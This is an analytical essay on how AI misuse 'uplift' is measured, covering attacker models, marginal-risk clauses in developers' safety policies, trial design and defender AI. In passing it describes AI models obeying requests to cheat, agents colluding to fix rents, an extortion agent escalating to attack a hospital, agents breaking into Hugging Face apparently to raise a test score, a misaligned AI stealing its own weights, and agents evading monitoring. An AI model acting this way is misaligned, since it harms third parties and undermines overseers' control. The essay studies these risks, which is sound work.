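expected harm = potential attackers × share who try × share who succeed × harm per success

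A potential attacker is anyone who might attack in some circumstances, including people who never will. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, 1% try in a given year, and 5% of those succeed. The table shows how AI could change the number who succeed.

| What AI does | People who try | Success rate | Successful attacks | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5% | 5 | None |
| Doubles the success rate | 100 | 10% | 10 | 5 points |
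| Triples the share who try | 300 | 5% | 15 | None |
| Triples the share who try, but newcomers succeed only 1% of the time | 300 | 2.3% | 7 | None |

The last case may be the most realistic, since people who attack only because AI is available could well be less capable than those who would have attacked anyway. In that case, the average success rate falls by more than half, but the number of successful attacks rises by 40%. Someone who looked only at success rates would conclude that AI had made attackers worse.

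Researchers have good reasons to set the goal themselves. If participants chose their own goals, their success rates would be hard to compare, and no ethical experiment could give people AI and wait to see whether they attacked anyone.

### Who companies imagine the attacker to be

AI companies describe potential attackers mostly by what they can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Other companies write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

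Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels, which allows 12,500 profiles. Two companies that both test "novices" may have quite different people in mind, so they could compare their trials more easily if they both used these attributes.

A profile can also change the design of a trial. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has little money and can use a university laboratory. This person doesn't need AI to explain basic biology, so Zhang suggests recruiting participants with expertise and testing whether AI helps them plan.

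The six attributes don't include motive. Zhang describes the graduate as ideologically committed, but most of the profile would also fit thousands of harmless students. The profile can help a company choose trial participants, but it can't help the company estimate how many such people would attack or whether AI would change that number.

### How AI could change the number of attackers

Uplift can bring in new attackers. In a simple economic model of crime, people attack if the chance of success times the gain is greater than what they expect to lose in money, effort and punishment. Suppose an attack would bring in $10,000 and the attacker values those losses at $800. At a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is $500 and the attack isn't worth trying. If AI raises the chance to 10%, the expected gain is $1,000 and the attack becomes worthwhile. A trial would measure the 5-point uplift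 but not how many people now find the crime worthwhile.

That model suits fraud better than terrorism, but AI could also affect ideological attackers by saving them time. Suppose an attack takes three months to prepare and half of the people planning one lose interest each month. Only one in eight would attempt it. If AI cut the preparation to one month, half would, which is four times as many. RAND's suggestion that AI gave novice hackers motivation as well as skills also supports the idea that AI could lead more people to attempt attacks, although the participants in its study had all volunteered to attack.

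Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate these effects in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each, they calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They use "uplift" to mean an increase in any of these four quantities, which is broader than its meaning in most trials.

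AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, partly by raising the number of attackers and attempts. No single quantity accounted for most of the added risk across the risk models. These figures are based on judgement. Nine human experts made estimates for one ransomware scenario, and AI models playing experts made estimates for all nine scenarios.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. The simulated experts came close to the humans on probabilities, but their estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Trials could improve the estimates of the chance of success, but they would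 do little to settle the larger disagreement about how many people will attack.

### Does delegating to AI make people less honest?

People may be more willing to do something wrong if a machine does it for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the first experiments, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a simple computer program do it.

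| How the participant reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the program exact rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. Someone who turned the dial towards profit never had to tell the program to report a six when the die showed a two. The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because any setting short of maximum accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers measured how much people over-reported.

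The effect mostly disappeared when people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for AI and those meant for human helpers. In a later experiment, participants had to report income that would be taxed for the Red Cross. On average, they wanted AI to declare 82.9% of it and human helpers to declare 85.0%. Vague instructions therefore seem to matter more than whether the helper is a machine.

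Human and AI helpers differed much more in how often they obeyed. Humans carried out only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models, all now old, carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die experiment. So even if people made the same requests, AI helpers would carry out 1.5 to nearly 4 times as many dishonest acts as human helpers.

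AI could make crimes that need accomplices easier to carry out. If a plan requires three helpers and each has a 40% chance of agreeing, all three will agree only about 6% of the time, and any of them might go to the police. Replacing the helpers with an AI system that obeys would remove this obstacle. A trial in which everyone works alone would not measure this benefit to the attacker.

The experiments tested whether people would over-report a die roll for a few cents, so they are better evidence about petty fraud than about violence such as attacking a hospital. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegation may also leave more evidence for investigators, which could deter some people.

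Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game where a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. The paper also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. In that experiment, the machine was the other party, not a helper. The effect of AI on honesty probably depends a good deal on the AI's role and how people instruct it.

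### If very few people want to attack

There is little evidence from real criminals that AI has brought many capable newcomers into cybercrime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that before the end of 2025, unskilled offenders gained little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made attack scripts they could already use. AI coding became common in these communities in 2026, but only people who were already skilled used it effectively. However, the study appeared in March, a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and newer agents need much less from their users.

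The study also suggests that AI could change who commits cybercrime without helping anyone attack. If AI leads to mass layoffs, some skilled programmers may turn to fraud and hacking. If 20 of them joined the 100 attackers in the earlier example and succeeded 40% of the time, the number of successful attacks would rise from 5 to 13, although measured uplift would be zero. This is speculative, and no trial of a chatbot or an agent could test it.

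A more general objection is that very few people want to cause mass harm, and lack of skill isn't what stops most of the others. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The stabbing of a British MP in 2010 cost at most about $75. Millions of people could afford an attack like that and would need no special skill to carry it out, yet hardly anyone attempts one.

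The objection is weaker for the most destructive weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had the intent, and Zhang puts the cost of its sarin programme at about $69 million in today's money. If an AI system had made the same work much cheaper, other groups with the same intent but less money might have been able to do it too.

Few people intend to carry out attacks, but this is limited reassurance because even a small increase in their number can be large in proportion. If one person in a million would attempt an attack and AI led one more in a million to do so, attempts would double. No survey could reliably detect a change that small.

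It is less clear that AI would have such an effect. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI got people to act, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. By analogy, AI might be better at pushing a violent movement's existing sympathisers to act than at creating new ones. But the analogy is weak, because signing a petition is easy and legal. An AI system could also talk people out of violence.

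### When the user leaves the method to the AI

An AI agent can also cause harm that its user never clearly chose. Köbis and colleagues mention several commercial cases. Ride-sharing algorithms set to maximise profit prompted drivers to move to create artificial price surges. A rental pricing algorithm marketed as a way to raise rents unlawfully fixed prices. A tool for writing reviews made up specific claims when given vague guidance.

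Uplift is hard to apply to cases like these because the formula requires researchers to specify an aim. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to increase their income, and the agent colludes with other landlords' agents to fix rents. If the aim is higher income, the landlord has gained uplift, but making more money isn't a harm in itself. If the aim is price fixing, the landlord never tried to do it, with or without AI. Researchers could get different answers from the same events, depending on which aim they chose.

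Asking what the landlord intended may not settle the matter because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. The landlord's explicit instruction was harmless, but a landlord who suspected collusion and didn't ask may have expected and welcomed it. The paper also warns against inferring that a model is misaligned from a bad outcome alone, which it compares to judging with hindsight.

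Criminals can give vague instructions too. If a gang tells an agent to get a ransom from a delivery company, the agent might increase the pressure by shutting down a hospital that depends on the company, which is a worse crime than the one the gang asked for.

### Should misuse and misalignment stay separate?

Most researchers would call the gang's plan misuse, because a person set out to do harm. They would probably call the hospital attack misalignment if the agent knew that nobody wanted it. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues for dropping this distinction. As AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something harmful on their own. After that first instruction, the agent's behaviour may look much the same as if it had started by itself.

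Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps too. Companies need similar systems to monitor users and models. Detecting a model that turns against its developer in certain situations is much like detecting one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. He also compares secret messages between AI systems to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, because in both cases an input leads a model to do something bad.

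He argues that who is involved matters more for governments. If the main danger is terrorists making biological weapons, a government might want to restrict open-weight models. If the main danger is other states, which will have powerful AI anyway, it might want more open models to help with defence.

Ngo proposes thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Defenders wouldn't usually need to know whether the people or the AI systems were in charge. The idea would fit the gang and its agent well, if the gang were powerful enough to matter. But because it is about seizing power, it fits less well with a lone poisoner who wants revenge, or with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, apparently to get a better test score.

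In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue for keeping misuse, where the user is the adversary, separate from misalignment, where the AI is, because the two need different safeguards. To guard against misuse, a company can vet users, train the model to refuse harmful requests and protect it from theft. Vetting users does nothing to stop an honest customer's agent from misbehaving, so for misalignment the company needs better ways to supervise and train the model, and should treat it like an employee who might be disloyal.

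Even so, monitoring and access controls appear in both of their plans, which supports Ngo's point about overlap. Shah and colleagues also accept that the categories can mix. Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights, and they recommend combining the safeguards for both problems. A larger gap is that neither misuse nor misalignment covers a government that builds an AI system to do harm, because they define both as harm that goes against the developer's intent. Ngo's coalitions can include such a government.

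Both categories can also miss carelessness. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk, argues that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests malicious intent. It predicts that most of the danger will come from selfish or negligent decisions under competitive pressure. The four-part formula would leave out the harm from a company that releases an unsafe agent to beat a rival, because the company isn't a potential attacker.

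Several commenters defended distinguishing cases by whether the developers wanted the outcome. One argued that if a would-be dictator couldn't control his own AI, the result would be an accident, because his wishes would no longer affect what happened. That classification seems right for predicting the harm, but a court would presumably still consider his attempt to become a dictator.

An operator's intent matters most once investigators know whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes harm by agents with benign operators from harm by agents with malicious ones, and notes that this affects the response but not the need to trace the agent first. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly separates malicious use of an agent from cases such as a shopping agent exceeding the authority its user implied.

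The dial experiment shows the danger of making responsibility depend on explicit instructions. Most people who used the dial asked for more profit without telling the program to lie. If the law punished people only for harm they had explicitly ordered, a wrongdoer would be safest giving an agent a profitable goal and not asking how it planned to reach it.

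## Uplift compared with what, when the baseline keeps moving?

An uplift figure depends partly on whether the baseline already includes AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Companies don't consistently specify which kind they mean, according to the paper's review of their safety frameworks.

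### How small steps add up

Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task without AI. Five models come out one after another, and each raises the chance by 4 percentage points. The companies have agreed to strengthen their safeguards if uplift reaches 10 points.

| Newest model | Chance of success | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | – |
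| First | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

No model triggers the alarm when each is compared with its predecessor, even though novices end up five times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. The third model does trigger it when the comparison is with novices' success rate at the start.

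Releasing models more often would make the rise even harder to notice. Ten models that each added 2 points would also bring novices to 25%, but the uplift from each would be half as large. The five models could also come from five different companies, each of which could truthfully report adding only 4 points. The workshop paper warns that individual models may appear safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

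Comparing a model with the previous one is still useful. If the first four models stay available, blocking the fifth lowers a novice's chance of success only from 25% to 21%, so 4 points is the correct measure of what that release changes. The 20 points measure the combined effect of all five models. A company could report both numbers, or limit the total rise in a year. If a new model came out every two months, a limit of 10 points a year would stop the third release, after six months.

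A pre-AI baseline becomes less informative over time. Once one model's uplift over that baseline passes the threshold for concern, every later model's will too, whether it improves on the previous model by 1 point or 30.

### The baselines companies use

For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. All three baselines exclude recent models, but a model's measured uplift can still depend on which one is used.

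OpenAI's baseline includes all tools as they were in 2021, while Google's removes only generative AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper and easier to use since 2021, OpenAI could mistake gains from better equipment for uplift from AI, whereas Google's baseline already includes that equipment. Anthropic's baseline includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so any help GPT-4 could give counts as uplift for Google but not for Anthropic.

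Suppose a team's chance of success is 5% with the tools of 2021, 7% with today's tools but no generative AI, 9% with the best AI of 2023 and 18% with a new model. Uplift would be 13 percentage points by OpenAI's baseline, 11 by Google's and 9 by Anthropic's. The model would therefore exceed a 10-point threshold at OpenAI and Google but not at Anthropic. None of the companies actually sets a numerical threshold, and their thresholds also concern different attackers, so the baseline is only one of several reasons they might disagree about a model. OpenAI's baseline may also change when it replaces its Preparedness Framework.

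Other companies leave more room for interpretation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reviewed thirteen published safety frameworks. Microsoft's comparison includes currently available open-weight models. Amazon looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Meta's critical threshold applies only if an attack would not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, Meta's rule could exempt two equally dangerous models, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other.

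### When rivals' models count

A company can measure a model's capabilities against a fixed baseline and still consider its rivals' models when deciding whether to release it. Google does this for misuse. If a model reaches a threshold on the fixed baseline, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. One factor it may consider is whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. A model can therefore be far above the threshold and still be acceptable to release.

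Google doesn't list rivals' models as a factor when it assesses safeguards for models that could automate AI research or escape human control. This makes sense because each additional AI system that might act on its own adds another chance of disaster. But Google may still consider how well rivals protect similar models from theft when it decides how much security its own model needs.

OpenAI's policy has a separate clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that under this policy OpenAI would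 consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The last condition still allows a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 51% and still have stronger safeguards than its rival, but 490 of every 1,000 harmful requests would get through instead of 100. Whether OpenAI could make such a reduction therefore depends largely on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI doesn't define what counts as a meaningful increase.

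Anthropic requires more disclosure and a further approval. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must assess the absolute risk from its models and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other companies, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how much the comparison affected its decision. In that case it must also describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

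Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board. The extra approval makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually, though Anthropic still decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role.

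Comparison with competitors can also make Anthropic stricter. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay its work until it does. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Both promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, and only when there is clear evidence about what competitors are doing.

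These clauses spread quickly. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this to cases where another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added comparisons with competitors in early 2025, and by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen companies and laboratories with frameworks had some version of the clause.

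### The case for marginal risk

Safeguards that make a model refuse questions about viruses also block some students and doctors, and they protect hardly anyone if attackers can get the same answers from another model. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Nobody knows the yearly probability that someone will cause a pandemic with a chatbot's help, but researchers can test whether novices do better with one tool than another. Williams and colleagues think the approach is generally sensible and object mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline.

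A 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues is cited as one of the works that brought marginal risk into debates about AI. It deals with open models, which developers can't recall once people have downloaded them. If a dangerous open model is already on thousands of computers, a company may achieve very little by withholding an equally capable one.

European transport regulation also compares risks. Under its "globally at least as good" principle, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that principle holds newcomers to a good standard, whereas the AI clauses let a company lower its protections towards those of a poorly protected rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

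### The case against it

Measuring marginal risk means treating other companies' behaviour as fixed. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and an attacker can use either. If both models have good safeguards, the attacker's chance of success is 5%. If either lacks them, it is 17%. Once one company has dropped its safeguards, the other can drop its own without adding any risk, and each can then say that restoring its safeguards alone would make no difference. Yet if both restored them, the attacker's chance of success would fall by 12 percentage points.

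Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and cites it as the reason its policy now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Google similarly warns that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant company adopts them. Both describe a real limit on what one developer can achieve, but a policy that adapts to this limit also makes it easier for all developers to leave the problem unsolved.

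Marginal risk can also look smallest when the total risk is highest. If a disaster can happen only once, and three companies each have an independent 50% chance of causing it, the total risk is 87.5%. A fourth such company raises it to about 94%, adding only 6 points because disaster was already likely. If each company's chance were 1%, the fourth would raise the total from about 3% to 4%, so it would be responsible for about a quarter of the risk. "Our contribution is small compared with everyone else's" is therefore a weak excuse when disaster is unlikely. When disaster is likely, the claim can be true, but only because the total risk is already alarmingly high. In practice the companies' risks aren't independent, since they use similar technology. If a shared flaw would make all the models fail together, an additional model adds less risk, but the total is no more acceptable.

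Even someone who accepts the reasoning may be unable to apply it. Williams and colleagues say the company has to establish first that the rival's model crossed a threshold, then that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and finally that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk. Establishing that a model has crossed a threshold is hard even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it was still unsure whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them confidential and testers can't detect all of them from the model's answers.

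The third step fails for harms that grow with the number of users. If one conversation in 10 million with a poorly protected chatbot contributes to a suicide, a second such chatbot with as many conversations doubles the number of these suicides. A second model can also increase misuse, because an attacker may combine two models with slightly different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

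Williams and colleagues also worry about how safeguards would erode. One careless release could lead several companies to relax their rules at once, or safeguards could weaken so gradually that nobody objects. They want public discussion before the practice becomes standard.

A small gain over existing models also doesn't mean those models are safe. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, warned that hackers don't need the most advanced models to do real harm, and that mid-tier systems can already help them. If the baseline already includes those systems, the uplift measurement leaves out the help they provide.

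### Running a trial while everything changes

The baseline can move during a single experiment. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, with a median of 110 participants per study. The researchers had approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed worked for an AI company, so companies' internal trials may have different problems.

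Companies sometimes change a model during a study without announcing it. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity experiment when a public model began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. Suppose a model gives 20 points of uplift in the first half of a trial and, after an update, 10 points in the second half. The trial's overall result would be about 15, which is wrong for both versions. If the update reaches only some participants, researchers also can't be sure that everyone in the AI group received the same help.

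People in the control group, who are supposed to work without AI, may use it anyway. An interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who don't receive the drug probably can't get it. If true uplift is 10 points and a fifth of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured difference shrinks to 8 points. Participants with AI may also pass on its advice to friends in the control group. Even if everyone follows the rules, researchers need to define "internet only" carefully, because search engines now display AI-written answers.

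Participants' skill with AI changes as well. One interviewee expected complete newcomers to gain little at first, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A model could therefore provide more uplift next year than it does today, even without an update. Another interviewee complained that people don't distinguish between how well users do with a model now and how well they might do after several years of practice. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to estimate how well users might do after that practice, because people will be able to use the model for years.

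Practice with AI could also change the baseline, because people keep what they have learned from a chatbot even when researchers take it away. A trial conducted in 2026 therefore can't fully recreate OpenAI's 2021 baseline, even if participants use only software from 2021.

The interviewees suggested several remedies:

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | Developers keep a fixed version available to researchers | The public may be using a different version by the time results appear |
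| The control group uses AI | Restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an "amnesty" in which people can admit cheating without penalty | Working conditions become less realistic, and excluding cheats can make the groups less comparable |
| Skill with AI varies | Test it beforehand, balance the groups, or train everyone | Training may make participants better than typical users |
| Studies use different comparisons | Agree on standard baselines and control groups for common settings | A standard can become outdated |

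The drawbacks are mostly inferences from how the remedies are designed, but Paskov and colleagues describe the same general trade-off. A short, tightly controlled study gives a cleaner comparison than a long, realistic one, which leaves more opportunity for cheating and updates. For safety decisions, the cleaner comparison seems the better starting point, if researchers state exactly which model, date and tools it applies to.

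One interviewee also suggested studying gradual product launches. If a company gives a new tool to some customers before others for reasons unrelated to their skill, researchers can compare the two groups cheaply. This could work well for measuring office productivity but would be much less useful for weapons, because hardly anyone tries to build them and those who do hide it.

### Defenders have AI too

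Most hacking trials give AI only to the attacker, although OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that the same abilities help defenders find and repair flaws.

Suppose researchers tested both sides with and without AI, and got these results:

| Attacker's chance of success | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 20% | 10% |
| Attacker with AI | 60% | 25% |

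An ordinary trial would measure uplift as the difference between the two figures in the first column, which is 40 points. If defenders have AI too, the uplift is 15 points. If both sides adopt AI at the same time, the chance of a successful attack rises by only 5 points, from 20% to 25%. All three results are correct, but only the last describes how the chance of a successful attack changes as AI spreads.

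AI defences don't spread evenly. A bank may have them while a small clinic has none, and attackers can choose the clinic, where their chance of success is 60%. Access policies affect who gets the advantage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to verified defenders. Help Net Security describes Anthropic as more cautious than OpenAI about widening access. Tight restrictions that keep a tool from attackers can also keep it from the small organisations that most need help.

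OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme in June 2026. The programme focuses on patching because OpenAI thinks AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them. Finding a serious flaw used to take rare expertise, but defenders now receive more reports than they can handle. More than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, have agreed to join a related effort, Patch the Planet.

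How long a company is exposed to an attack depends on both how fast attackers work and how fast it installs fixes. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and the company needs 40 days to install the fix, so it is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the company's to 10, the exposure falls to 8 days, even though attackers are 15 times as fast. But if the company's time falls only to 20 days, its exposure rises to 18. AI can write a patch quickly, but a hospital may have to test it on equipment that it can't easily switch off.

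Ordinary precautions matter too. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, argues that isolated networks, monitoring and safe patching will be more important than ever. He also describes designing systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail together. If an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past each of three such controls, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. If AI doubles the chance at each control, the overall chance rises to 0.8%, which is eight times as high but still small.

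Tests on undefended targets can therefore mislead in either direction. A test with only one control would find 10 percentage points of uplift and a ratio of 2, when the full system has 0.7 points and a ratio of 8. It would exaggerate the number of extra break-ins per attempt and understate how much AI has weakened the protection. Uplift also depends on how easily intruders are detected. If monitoring catches half of the unaided intruders but 80% of those using a clumsy agent, success rates fall from 20% to 10% without AI and from 60% to 12% with it. Most of the uplift then disappears, unless the agent learns to avoid detection.

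A cybersecurity researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues raised this concern about realism, asking why anyone should care about uplift in an unrealistic laboratory. That is a little too harsh, since many real organisations are badly defended. It is reasonable to apply such results to them, but not to a well-run bank.

### Which risks change fastest?

Cyber is probably the area where measurements become outdated soonest, because attackers' tools, defenders' tools and the targets are all software. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Less than 17 months later, OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. RAND's trial of novice hackers took about five months, and by early 2026 the length of hacking task that the best models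 could complete was doubling in less time than that.

OpenAI has partly stopped waiting for such measurements and plans as though each new model could reach the company's High threshold for cybersecurity. Some of this preparation is unnecessary if a model turns out to be weak, but OpenAI can put safeguards in place without waiting for a trial whose results may arrive after the next model is released.

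In biology, AI advice improves as fast as the models do, but growing cells and teaching someone manual lab skills still take weeks. Defence takes even longer, because people have to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Google cites the difficulty of building defences as a reason to protect models that provide uplift with biological weapons from theft. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defence and adaptation by society to limit the damage from a stolen model. It still recommends the same level of security for both, partly because the attackers who would gain most in biology probably couldn't steal a well-protected model.

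For persuasion, the human baseline hardly moves. A champion debater in 2026 is presumably about as good as one in 2020, so changes in measured uplift mostly reflect changes in the AI. The audience may change more, if people get used to arguing with chatbots or learn to distrust them.

Progress in AI research itself changes the baseline, so a company has to choose whether to compare its current pace of research with its past pace or with the pace it would have now without AI. Suppose research would have slowed to half its former pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI kept it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic addressed this case in July 2026 and decided that it would not meet the company's threshold, because a steady pace gives less reason to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant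 to detect.

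## What can supplement or replace uplift?

Nothing yet replaces uplift for judging how much AI helps a human attacker. But uplift trials are slow, and they are a poor measure of the risk from an AI system that acts by itself. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed better trials, fixed capability thresholds, numerical risk models, safety cases and closer monitoring after release. These methods overlap a good deal, since a risk model needs results from trials, and a safety case can draw on all the other methods.

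### Better trials

Vaccaro and colleagues want companies to measure uplift routinely and publish the results in a standard form. They reviewed earlier studies and found results that are hard to reconcile. For example, Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people draft plans for acquiring bioweapons, and reported an uplift ratio of 2.1 in one document and 1.5 in another. Only the higher ratio was statistically significant. Anthropic gave no sample size for either, so readers can't tell whether the difference came from the participants, the scoring or chance.

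Trials also have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as making an ordinary protein instead of a toxin. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task with 18 numbers, for features such as the expertise it requires and how easily others could detect it, and then calculating how similar two tasks are. In their example, the similarity between a stand-in and the task of concern is 0.78. They convert this into a probability that uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other:

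chance that the stand-in is valid = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity))

The result is 88%, but the formula's numbers are only illustrative, and it still gives 68% when the similarity is zero. To replace those numbers with real data, researchers would have to measure uplift on many pairs of tasks, which for the most dangerous tasks is the experiment they were trying to avoid.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores, because models change faster than anyone can run trials. Researchers would use past trials to work out how uplift rises with each score. A company could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast exceeded a preset level. The method needs far more trials than exist. The review lists nine sets of results, only one of them on hacking. RAND and others have since published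 more, but used different tasks and kinds of AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for designing, analysing and publishing trials. They include a template for stating a result that specifies the people, the AI, the effect, the comparison and the period. Stated this way, the Active Site result would cover only novices doing three core laboratory tasks with mid-2025 models, compared with using the internet alone. A rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the effect at −9 to 6 percentage points. Applying the result to trained biologists or to an agent from 2026 would require more evidence.

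The guidelines require a P value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 because they consider it worse to miss a dangerous model. A trial with a 5% chance of missing a real effect at the 0.05 threshold would have about a 21% chance of missing it at 0.005. Bringing that back down to 5% would take about 50% more participants.

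The looser standard seems better for decisions about safeguards, since a company can relax a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. The guidelines recommend grading evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of calling it significant or not, so a company could choose to act on suggestive evidence.

The size of effect that researchers look for may matter even more. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold ratio as an example of the smallest effect of concern. In the Active Site trial, that would have meant a rise from 6.6% to 33%, which the trial would almost certainly have detected. It could easily have missed a doubling, though twice as many successful attackers would still matter.

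Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. The guidelines are also demanding, and a team can't safely adopt only the easy ones, because careful randomisation doesn't make up for measuring the wrong outcome. A team that follows them all can still face the practical difficulties that researchers described to Paskov and colleagues, such as models that change during a study.

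### Capability thresholds without a comparison group

Instead of measuring uplift, a company can choose a level of ability that it considers dangerous and test whether the model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that go with this approach. Companies promise to halt deployment or development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready, and to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their abilities.

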